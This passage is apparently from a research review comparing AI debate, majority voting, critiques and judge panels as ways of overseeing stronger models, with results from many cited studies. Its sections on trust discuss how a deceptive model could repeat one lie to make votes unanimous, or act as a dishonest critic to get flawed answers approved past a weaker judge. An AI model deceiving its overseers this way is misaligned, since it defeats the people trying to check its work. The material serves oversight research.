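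In 2025, Choi and colleagues tested three forms of multi-agent debate on seven benchmarks, with five agents. Their vote counted only the agents' five opening answers, while a debate with two rounds of revision produced fifteen answers. Voting still had the higher average accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single answer averaged 72.0 percent, the best debate 73.8 percent and the vote 76.9 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent.

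The result for Qwen depends heavily on one benchmark, arithmetic, where the vote scored 99 percent, a single answer 81 percent and the debate 76 percent. Without arithmetic, the debate and the vote both average about 73 percent. The vote's lead was broader with Llama, where it beat the best debate on six of the seven benchmarks.

### The theorem that debate alone does not help

Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After every round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer, including itself.

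An agent with a weight of six on the right answer and four on the wrong one is right 60 percent of the time. If it reads five answers, of which three are right on average, its expected weights become nine and six, and it is still right 60 percent of the time. A particular round may move the agent toward the right answer or away from it, but the expected change is zero, which makes the process a martingale.

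The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the quality of the arguments. It also assumes that each agent reads peers that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition, but agents that read only their neighbors in a line or ring may not. Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for the pooled belief of a group of different models, if all the agents read each other and start with the same total weight.

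The theorem concerns the accuracy of a single agent, so the final vote can still get worse. Agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes. If the agents always agreed after discussion and each remained 60 percent accurate, the final vote would also be right 60 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a majority of nine independent votes.

To test how much agents could gain from recognizing the truth, the researchers made each Qwen agent keep the right answer once it had given it. Average accuracy rose to between 82 and 84 percent. This method requires an answer key, so the result is only an upper limit. A practical version, in which agents kept an answer that matched the majority, scored higher than ordinary debate but slightly lower than a plain majority vote.

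### Twenty-three models and nine votes

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 23 openly available models. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a vote over nine independent answers. Each task had 100 problems.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
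| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three tasks with room for improvement. But it was statistically indistinguishable from a majority vote of nine answers on three tasks, and worse on CommonsenseQA (p = 0.011).

The two methods produced almost the same amount of text, but the debaters also reread each other's answers. As a result, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. If reading cost as much as writing, one debate would have cost as much as about 30 votes.

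The agents did correct one another. Across all agents and problems, 7.6 percent of answers changed from wrong to right and 4.0 percent from right to wrong. This net gain departs from the martingale model, in which debate does not change expected accuracy, but agents could produce it just by following a majority that is usually right. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent after the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. Voting on the same number of answers improved accuracy at least as much.

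Supporters of multi-agent debate often argue that it needs different models, whose errors are less likely to coincide. Ferreira and colleagues assembled 80 teams of three models and compared each debate with a vote over nine answers from the same team. Debate scored 88.4 percent and voting 89.4 percent, and a second set of problems produced a similar gap. Using different models helped, but voting was enough to get the benefit. In 19 cases, a team of weak or middling models beat its best member by at least ten points after a debate. The average improvement in those cases was 13.5 points with debate and 16.4 with voting.

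Giving the agents different personas lowered accuracy. The largest drop, 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA, came when the three personas were nearly identical. The researchers suggest that similar personas add a shared bias that voting cannot remove.

The researchers also found an error that had made debate look worse than it was. Models that reason at length had filled the space available for the transcript, so some agents returned empty answers in the last round, which the scoring program marked as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points at first, but by only 0.06 points after the researchers reran the affected cases with more space. Earlier studies may contain similar errors.

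### Separating the discussion from the second look

Multi-agent debate lets each agent reconsider its answer, which could help even if the other agents' arguments are useless. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with two controls. In one, ten agents revised their own answers over three rounds without seeing anyone else's. In the other, the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Debate and both controls ended with a vote. The tasks were GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school mathematics problems with larger ones, and some difficult MMLU subjects.

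| Task and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Isolated revision | Tokens: debate | Tokens: isolated revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 17,401 | 6,170 |
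| MMLU, Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored below isolated revision in every case while using 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens. It was significantly worse than the better control for Qwen and Ministral on both tasks, but not for Llama. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, nearly all the extra tokens were input. Debate used 15,812 input tokens and 2,428 output tokens per problem, compared with 3,060 input and 2,336 output for isolated revision.

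Agents often adopted the previous round's most common answer, in up to 85.5 percent of cases. Ministral had a different problem on GSM-Hard, where agents with a right answer abandoned it 70 percent of the time after reading the other agents' responses. At least one Ministral agent had the right answer on 53 percent of the problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7 percent.

These figures come from an unguided exchange between small models. The researchers also shortened each agent's reasoning to 140 tokens before showing it to the others, which may have removed the steps needed to tell a good argument from a bad one. The controls show that exchanging these short excerpts did harm, but they are weaker evidence against discussions in which agents can read complete arguments.

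*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested different ways for a group of agents to reach a decision. With Llama 3 8B, requiring consensus worked better than voting on knowledge questions (36.0 against 31.1 percent on one set), but voting worked much better on long murder mysteries (54.8 against 28.4 percent). Adding agents tended to help, while adding rounds of discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy. Accuracy rose by up to 3.3 percent when every agent drafted an answer before reading any others, which fits the idea that a vote benefits from independent answers. These results can help in designing a multi-agent debate, but they don't show whether debate is worth using, because the study didn't include an equal-cost vote without discussion.

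### The same limit on generated text

*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) limited each method to 960 generated tokens per question. A single model call could use all 960, three votes could use 320 each, or two agents could debate for three rounds before a moderator decided. MuSiQue questions require several facts from different passages.

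| Task and model | One answer | Three votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Voting won twice, while debate and the single answer each won once. Ministral probably scored poorly with voting on GSM8K because the sampling setting added too much randomness for arithmetic.

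A token ceiling doesn't show how many tokens each method actually used. On MuSiQue, the median vote used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the median debate used between 422 and 518. Debate's only win therefore came on a task where it generated several times as much text as the vote, enough for an overseer to have run more than three votes instead.

The researchers also looked for a way to predict which questions needed debate. With Llama on MuSiQue, all three votes differed on 74 questions. Debate corrected 16 of the vote's errors on these questions and introduced two new ones. Debate could be expected to help when there is no majority, but drawing more votes might also have helped. Using debate only when all three votes differed beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, but neither gain was statistically significant.

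Disagreement among the votes was not a reliable sign that debate would help. Llama's debates were right on 47 questions that the vote got wrong. According to the published counts, the three votes were unanimous on 17 of these and split two to one on another 14. (The paper describes 66 percent of the 47 as unanimous, but that figure is correct only if it includes the two-to-one splits.) Counting votes cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a confident right answer.

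### Cases where debate beat the vote

A few studies report that debate beats a majority vote. In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) asked GPT-4o to infer product details, such as a shoe's heel height, from a picture and a title. Two agents debating for five rounds reportedly scored 87.9 percent using ten calls, compared with 86.7 percent for a vote over ten separate calls.

Another table in the paper gives 86.8 percent for the same five-round debate. The higher figure matches what you get by choosing the best number of rounds for each product type after seeing the results. The remaining lead of 0.14 points is about two of the 1,610 products.

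A shorter debate offers better evidence for the method. With two rounds and four calls, it scored 87.4 percent, 0.7 points above the ten-call vote. The difference is about 12 products and could be due to chance, but the debate used fewer calls. The agents could also point each other to different evidence, such as by checking a size in the title against the picture. If the gain holds up, it would most likely appear on tasks where each agent can overlook something that another can easily confirm.

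*HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a system in which different models debate and a weighted vote settles the remaining disagreements. It scored 54.0 percent on GPQA, compared with 52.5 percent when independent agents decided by a simple majority, a difference of three questions out of 198. Ferreira and colleagues also found one significant exception on MMLU, where teams of four models in which the weakest member appeared twice scored 2.8 points higher with debate than with a vote over 15 answers.

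All three exceptions have small margins, and two involve choosing among many configurations. Discussion may still help on particular tasks, but these exceptions do not outweigh the much larger body of comparisons in which voting matched or beat multi-agent debate at lower cost.

### Whether the finding applies to judged debate

Judged debate may beat a majority vote even though multi-agent debate does not. The case against multi-agent debate depends on several premises that hold in that setting but often fail when a weak judge oversees a stronger model.

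Majority voting improves accuracy only if each vote is right more than half the time. If the votes come from the judge, that may not be true in the cases where the judge needs help. In the hidden-story experiment by Khan and colleagues, the unaided model judge was right 48 percent of the time. A majority of nine independent votes at that accuracy would be right about 45 percent of the time. Votes from the stronger model are more likely to be accurate, but the overseer is then deferring to that model. Voting makes this deference more reliable by removing some of the model's random errors.

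Majority voting also requires the overseer to trust the model being sampled. The agents in the multi-agent studies were all trying to find the right answer. A model that wanted to deceive its overseer could tell the same lie nine times, and the vote would be unanimous. Using the majority answer as a training reward would then reinforce the lie. None of the voting experiments tested for this kind of deception, which is one of the main reasons debate includes an opponent.

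The martingale theorem also assumes that the listener treats answers as votes. In a judged debate with two sides, each answer has one supporter, so the judge can't decide by counting and has to decide which argument is better. The theorem's assumption rules out this kind of judgment. If the judge can recognize a sound objection, debate can move the verdict toward the truth, much as the agents improved when the researchers preserved their right answers. Whether real judges do this has to be tested, and the model judges in earlier experiments often failed to use correct objections.

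Finally, voting requires answers that a program can count. Two good summaries of an article may share hardly a sentence, so Choi and colleagues could not apply a majority vote to summaries. This limitation matters less for oversight, because a program can always count verdicts. An overseer can ask the judge nine times whether a summary is accurate and take the majority verdict. That is the most relevant vote to compare with judged debate, but the *VeRA* experiment did not include it.

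The multi-agent studies make it more likely that part of judged debate's gain over a single verdict comes from extra computation. Comparing debate with a majority vote over repeated verdicts would test this explanation, but voting would do little to correct errors that the judge makes every time. Human judges can vote too, but their time makes each extra vote expensive.

### Choosing what a weak judge sees

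The 2018 paper that proposed debate included an early image experiment that comes closer to comparing judged debate with voting. The researchers trained a judge to recognize handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels. One had to name and defend the right digit, and the other a wrong one. A search algorithm chose their moves, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

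With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9 percent after a debate. With four, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The test was demanding in that the honest debater had to beat all nine possible lies about an image. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest side won only 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four.

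The experiment compared the debaters' choices only with random selection. The results therefore show that debaters can choose more informative pixels than chance would, but not that they had to be opponents, since a single adviser might have done as well.

In August 2026, researchers published a successor that includes this comparison. The judge sees four of an image's 36 square cells. In consultancy, one adviser names a class, such as a digit or a type of clothing, and selects all four cells. In debate, the adviser still names a class, but an opponent selects two of the four cells. Advisers and opponents both try to influence the judge, with no built-in preference for the truth. The main measure is how often the adviser names the right class, which corresponds to proposer accuracy.

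The first set of tests used a fixed judge trained only on random cells. These tests varied the agents' strength through quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its best few options. The strongest agent always takes the best option. The weakest chooses cells at random, so its best strategy is to name the class that the judge would favor on average over all 58,905 possible selections of four cells. This average is an ensemble of the judge, similar to a vote in which each voter sees a different random sample of the evidence.

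| Images | Ensemble of the judge | Strongest consultancy | Strongest debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

The debate figures are for four alternating turns, and the altered images lack the simplest statistical differences between classes. Consultancy got worse as the adviser grew stronger, by as much as 22.8 points. A strong adviser can search for the rare selection of cells that makes the judge confident in a wrong class. Debate stayed roughly level because an opponent controls half the cells, which makes such a selection much harder to achieve.

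But debate hardly improved on the ensemble. At full strength it was behind on three of the six image sets, and at the best strength for each set it led by only 0.4 to 2.9 points. The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly kept the adviser from exploiting the judge's errors and added little information of its own.

In the second set of tests, the judge trained on the selections the agents made, with the correct labels. Each protocol had a budget of 1,296 possible selections per image. The consultant tried 1,296 sets of four cells, while the adviser in a two-turn debate tried 36 pairs of cells with 36 possible replies to each. The budgets did not match fully, because some debate rules required more computation to score each selection.

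With trained judges, the advantage of debate disappeared. When the judge also saw which class the adviser had named, it was right on 94.4 percent of the digits with consultancy and 93.4 to 94.1 percent with two-turn debates. On the altered clothing images, it was right on 75.5 percent with consultancy and 75.4 to 76.2 percent with two-turn debates. Four-turn debates did worse on both, and the researchers could not explain why. The judge had learned mostly to accept the adviser's answer while penalizing the lies it could detect, which was enough to keep the adviser largely honest.

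A shuffled control presented cells chosen by the same debate procedure in random order, to test whether the judge benefited from knowing which side had revealed each cell. Knowing this helped when the judge did not know the named class. In one version of the digit debate, it raised accuracy from 87.0 to 92.3 percent with two turns and from 73.7 to 85.2 percent with four. The judge may simply have used the order to work out which digit the adviser was defending. When the judge could see the named class, shuffling sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it, by at most 2.4 points.

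The tests with a fixed judge are closer to real oversight in one way. Training the judge required correct labels, which an overseer lacks on the questions that matter most. The 2018 researchers kept their judge fixed for that reason. People's errors are also hard to train away, so an opponent that stops a strong adviser from exploiting those errors could be valuable even if it adds no information.

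The experiment is a weaker guide to debates that depend on arguments, because its agents could reveal evidence but could not explain it. When the researchers let them attach a one-bit signal to each cell, the agents mostly used it to repeat the adviser's claim, and accuracy barely changed. The ensemble also benefited from the use of images, because random cells of an image usually point toward the right class. Random lines from a long book would seldom answer a question about its plot, so such an ensemble would be a much weaker competitor in the hidden-story experiments.

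## Debate compared with one critique or one stronger judge

An overseer can get a single better-informed opinion instead of more votes from the same judge, either by showing the judge one critique from a stronger model or by using a stronger model as the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested both alternatives alongside debate, so their study is the most direct evidence on whether the rest of a debate adds enough to justify running it.

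### Five pairs of models

The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, a collection with hidden tests, and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution to each, and a weaker judge, which could see the whole problem, marked it correct or incorrect. The study compared four formats:

- Answer alone: the judge sees only the proposed solution.
- Open consultancy, the main baseline: the proposer also defends its solution in two speeches.
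- One critique: the judge sees the solution and a critic's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with it.
- Debate: after the critique, the proposer and critic exchange two rounds of speeches.

The critic was the same model as the proposer, and it was free to agree. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, published the macro-F1 scores for all five pairs:

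| Strong model and judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
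| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points on the first three pairs, although one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. On the last two pairs, the differences were indistinguishable from zero, but the experiment could have missed a gain of 3 to 5 points.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the number of wrong answers that judges approved. Wrongly approved answers fell from 16.0 to 8.7 percent of the total with the larger Qwen pair, from 18.3 to 8.3 percent with Gemini, and from 27.7 to 18.5 percent with Claude. Judges rarely rejected correct answers in either format.

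### When the critic helped

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Both conditions held for the three successful pairs and failed for the other two.

Debate could fail even when the strong model was better at checking answers than at producing them. The strong models solved 60 to 74 percent of the tasks themselves but judged 76 to 91 percent of the proposed answers correctly, and this gap was also large in the two pairs where debate failed. In those pairs, the critic had no real advantage over a judge that read the answer alone.

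The researchers measured checking by having Claude Opus review transcripts and record, for example, whether the judge had traced the program itself. In the successful pairs, judges did such work in 78 to 100 percent of their correct verdicts in every format. The gpt-oss judge did it in 82 percent of correct verdicts after consultancy, but only 31 percent after debate and 16 percent after one critique. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67, 53 and 25 percent, in the same order.

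Two programming problems illustrate the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a requested total. The proposer's code accepted any total of at least n for a tree with n nodes, although the minimum is 2n − 1. When the Qwen judge read only the answer, it retraced the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge tested a three-node tree with a total of 3, saw that this was impossible, and rejected the program. In the other problem, the critic correctly warned that the code failed when the input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrongly replied that the code handled zero separately and approved the code with 99 percent confidence.

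Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers warn. Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough. No person checked the transcript reviews, and every judge came from the same model family as its critic, so the two may have shared blind spots.

The June figures also raise doubts about whether the judge checked the critic's view independently. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues now suspect that the judge was mostly accepting the critic's view. This can happen even when a judge traces a program carefully, if it tests only what the critic suggested.

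Checking a few claims can make a judge worse. In a small 2026 experiment, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about invented countries, and the judge could have another model check whether particular statements matched a hidden description. Without any checks, a 70B judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9 percent of debates. That rate rose to 8.8 percent with one check and 9.4 percent with two, then fell to 5.3 percent with five. An 8B judge's rate rose from 18.6 percent with no checks to 26.1 percent with two.

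The smaller judge usually went wrong by confirming a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The larger judge more often asked about a true statement in wording that the description did not exactly support, received a "no", and then discounted what the honest debater said. Better wording would prevent some of these errors, but the result shows that a check is useful only if it is relevant to the disputed point.

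### A harder baseline on mathematics

The June update added three pairs on competition mathematics, and Elasky and colleagues now count gains for debate over consultancy on five of eight pairs. That count depends on using consultancy as the baseline. On mathematics, every judge did worse after consultancy than after reading the answer alone, because the proposer's defense persuaded judges to accept wrong answers. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate, above its 0.682 after consultancy but slightly below its 0.750 with the answer alone.

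Compared with the answer alone, one critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points on four of the eight pairs. On the other four, it changed the score by no more than 2.3 points in either direction. The critique therefore helps substantially on some pairs, but the case for it is narrower than the comparison with consultancy suggests.

Mathematics is also a less reliable test than code. The researchers left it out of their original paper because a judge that rejects a faulty argument counts as wrong if the argument's final number happens to be right.

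### What the rest of the debate added

On the three successful pairs in the original study, the judge gave the same verdict after one critique as after a full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. The remaining cases favored neither format. Rebuttals may still matter in training, which the study did not test.

Elasky and colleagues also estimated the cost per task, leaving out the original solution, which every format needs:

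| Strong model and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | $0.016 | $0.035 | $0.021 | $0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | $0.06 | $0.22 | $0.13 | $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | $0.43 | $1.48 | $0.76 | $1.55 |

One critique was cheaper and more accurate than consultancy for all three pairs, and cost between a quarter and half as much as debate. With Gemini, a critique added seven cents per verdict to the cost of showing the answer alone and prevented 15 errors per hundred verdicts, so it is worth adding if an error costs more than about 47 cents. The rebuttals added another 36 cents per verdict and corrected one verdict out of 120. Even if that correction was not luck, the rebuttals would be worth adding only if an error cost more than 43 dollars.

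A test on the programming problems used two independent consultants, each defending its own solution, to check whether debate's lead over consultancy came simply from the extra text. For the larger Qwen pair, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.717, which could be chance and is far below debate's 0.833. For the smaller Qwen pair, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638.

More advocacy is evidently a poor substitute for criticism. But this control gave the judge two solutions to grade rather than two assessments of the same solution, and the team did not run it on the puzzles. They also did not try several independent verdicts on one answer.

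Part of debate's gain over consultancy on code comes from the judge's instructions, which told it to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own test. Removing these and similar clauses raised consultancy's score from 0.692 to 0.774 and debate's only from 0.833 to 0.847, which cut debate's lead from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The longer prompt seems to have encouraged the judge to invent faults. With that prompt, the judge rejected one correct program, which both debaters endorsed, for an error that the code explicitly guarded against.

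The simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in all four formats, partly because the judge returned more verdicts that the scoring program could not read.

### Earlier work on single critiques

Researchers first studied critiques as a way to help human reviewers. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, some people saw eight model-written critiques of a summary while looking for its flaws. They found a planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people without the critiques, and took only slightly longer. The share of the reviewers' own criticisms that were valid hardly changed, at 71 percent with help and 73 percent without.

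In the same study, critiques helped a large model revise its summaries, but drawing several revisions without critiques and keeping the best one seemed to work better for a similar amount of computing. The model could also sometimes detect a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. This gap appeared on summaries and logic problems but not on arithmetic or reading comprehension. Where it exists, a judge that reads only the critique misses flaws that the model can detect but can't explain.

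McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used real programming requests. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, on human ratings of its critiques. Contractors had planted subtle bugs in most of the training examples. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

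The model also reported more bugs that did not exist. Longer lists caught more real problems but included more false ones, so McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques per answer and kept the one with the best score, using a scoring rule they could adjust to favor longer or shorter lists. People who edited CriticGPT's reviews kept most of the real bugs and removed some of the false ones. The researchers warned that a single critique might be substantially weaker than consultancy or debate. The later results on code and puzzles suggest that it is not substantially weaker, at least for judging finished answers.

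*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) further supports the idea that criticism is easier than problem-solving. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 15.7 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 95.3 percent of its critiques. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the criticized answers were wrong, and it uses GPT-5.4's judgment as the standard of correctness. The gpt-oss results also show that a capable critic does not necessarily improve a judge.

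### Putting a stronger model in the judge's seat

Elasky and colleagues tested a stronger judge directly with the larger Qwen pair. They kept all the solutions and speeches but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written them. With the answer alone, the score rose from 0.661 to 0.801, about three quarters of the gain from giving the weaker judge a critique. After one critique or a debate, the stronger judge did no better than the weaker one. With the stronger judge, debate's lead over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points, and with the simpler prompt it was 1.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

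A critique still helped the stronger judge somewhat, raising its score from 0.801 to 0.847. But the critic was also the 122B model, and its own macro-F1, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.86. The same model therefore assessed the same solutions better as critic than as judge, probably because the instructions differed. A fair test of a stronger judge should use the best available instructions for checking an answer.

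The critic's accuracy matters for the other successful pairs too:

| Strong model and judge | Judge, answer alone | Critic's own verdict | Judge after one critique | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 78.3% | 89.3% | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 80.7% |

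In all three cases, the judge's final accuracy was within three points of the critic's. This suggests that an overseer could skip the judge, ask the critic whether the answer is correct, and do about as well for less money, though the paper does not draw this inference. The critic's share of the cost is roughly 7 cents with Gemini and 33 cents with Claude, calculated by subtracting the cost of judging the answer alone from the cost of the one-critique format. A full debate costs about seven times as much with Gemini and five times as much with Claude.

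### Panels of weaker judges and longer reasoning

An overseer could instead combine several cheap judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per question. On one set of questions, the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. On another set, the best member beat the panel.

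The nine judges shared so many mistakes that they were worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. Under a standard formula, if the errors of every pair of judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.375, nine judges are worth 2.25 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than 2.7.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, reached a similar result with 16 small models. A majority vote of three judges was 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best judge alone, which scored 89.55 percent, and letting judges debate lowered accuracy in every arrangement tested. However, the judges were given the correct answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers, which is much easier than overseeing a model working on a problem nobody has solved.

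These comparisons favor the single judge in one respect, because researchers used labeled data to pick the best judge. An overseer without labels may not know which judge is best, and a panel limits the damage from choosing badly. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) cites evidence that weak judges can also help if they detect different things. Laddha and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Verga and colleagues in which a varied panel of small models beat one large judge.

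Some earlier studies found that discussion between judges helped. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, reports that the ChatEval system's agreement with human ratings of open-ended answers was 10 to 16 percent higher than a single prompted agent's. The single agent used fewer calls, so part of this gain may come from extra computation.

Reading the reasons behind verdicts may be more useful than taking a majority vote. In *RTLC* (2026), a model produced ten candidate verdicts, then critiqued them all and chose a final verdict in one further call. The final verdict differed from the majority on 24 items and was right on 18 of them. This method doesn't require an exchange between opponents.

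Letting one judge reason longer has mixed effects. Laddha and colleagues compared verdicts of at most ten tokens with verdicts of up to 8,192. The short verdicts were better for eight of 13 judges on mathematics, but the longer ones were better for eight of 13 on general questions. On one set of pronoun puzzles, longer reasoning raised a 4B model's accuracy from 71 to 95 percent.

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) lists several studies in which one long line of reasoning matched or beat debate on the same budget when the task was to answer questions rather than judge answers. One of them is *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026). But the debaters in that study were told to output only their final answers, so the model choosing between them had no arguments to assess, and the result is weak evidence about judged debate.

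Another way to strengthen the judge is to train a specialist one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that this made most judges more consistent. The benefit may not last, though, since *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that such judges struggled with answers from newer, stronger models, which are the answers an overseer needs help judging.

None of these experiments compared a strong judge with a panel or debate of weaker judges at the same monetary cost, so it remains unclear in general which gives better results for the money. The nine-judge result nearly answers the question for that panel, which used nine calls and gained almost nothing over one.

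### The argument from trust

Asking the strongest model directly and majority voting both work only if the model is honest, and oversight protocols exist for cases where the overseer cannot assume this. If a model is trying to get a flawed answer approved, another copy of it may approve the answer too, and an overseer that accepts the critic's verdict is trusting the critic instead of the proposer. The same objection applies to using the strongest model as judge, unless the overseer has a stronger model that it can trust and whose only drawback is expense.

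The experiments on code and puzzles do not resolve this objection, because the critics in them were trying to be accurate. A commenter on the June update called the protocol "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both cooperative and competitive versions in training.

A weak judge protects the overseer only if it corrects more of the critic's errors than it introduces. One way to read the recall figures for the larger Qwen pair is that the judge stays right in 87.5 percent of the cases where the critic is right and overrules the critic in 46.6 percent of the cases where the critic is wrong. On that reading, the judge improves on the critic only if the critic is right less than about 79 percent of the time. The judge therefore isn't worth adding to an honest critic that is right 89 percent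 of the time, but it could be valuable with a critic that often lies, provided it catches deliberate lies as often as honest mistakes.

Testing this would require critics that sometimes try to get wrong answers approved and right ones rejected, without the judge knowing when. Researchers could then compare the critic's verdicts with the judge's verdicts after one critique and after a debate on the same solutions. If the judge's accuracy fell as far as the critic's, the judge would offer no protection.

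Rebuttals might also be more useful in such a test. In one of the programming debates, an honest critic wrongly rejected a correct program because the critic overlooked a step that updated a counter, and the proposer's reply pointed out that step. A judge that reads only one critique never sees such a reply. Honest critics raised false objections to between 3 and 11 percent of the programming solutions, and a dishonest critic could raise one to any solution.

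## Human judges, their biases and their time

The judges in the experiments on code and puzzles were models, but most oversight protocols are meant to serve people. People bring their own beliefs to a question, and their time is usually the most expensive part of a protocol. A debate that helps a model judge may therefore not help a person, or may help too little to justify the time spent reading it.

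### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people with strong prior views. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 who held mainstream scientific beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of them. They judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. After giving a first answer, the participants read either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or the arguments of a single GPT-4o consultant, whose side the researchers assigned at random. Both formats had three rounds, and participants could ask questions in each round.

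| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Each format had 448 sessions. The skeptics improved under both, with no significant difference between the two. Debate's advantage came mostly from the mainstream judges, whom consultants often talked out of correct answers. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept it only 39.5 percent of the time.

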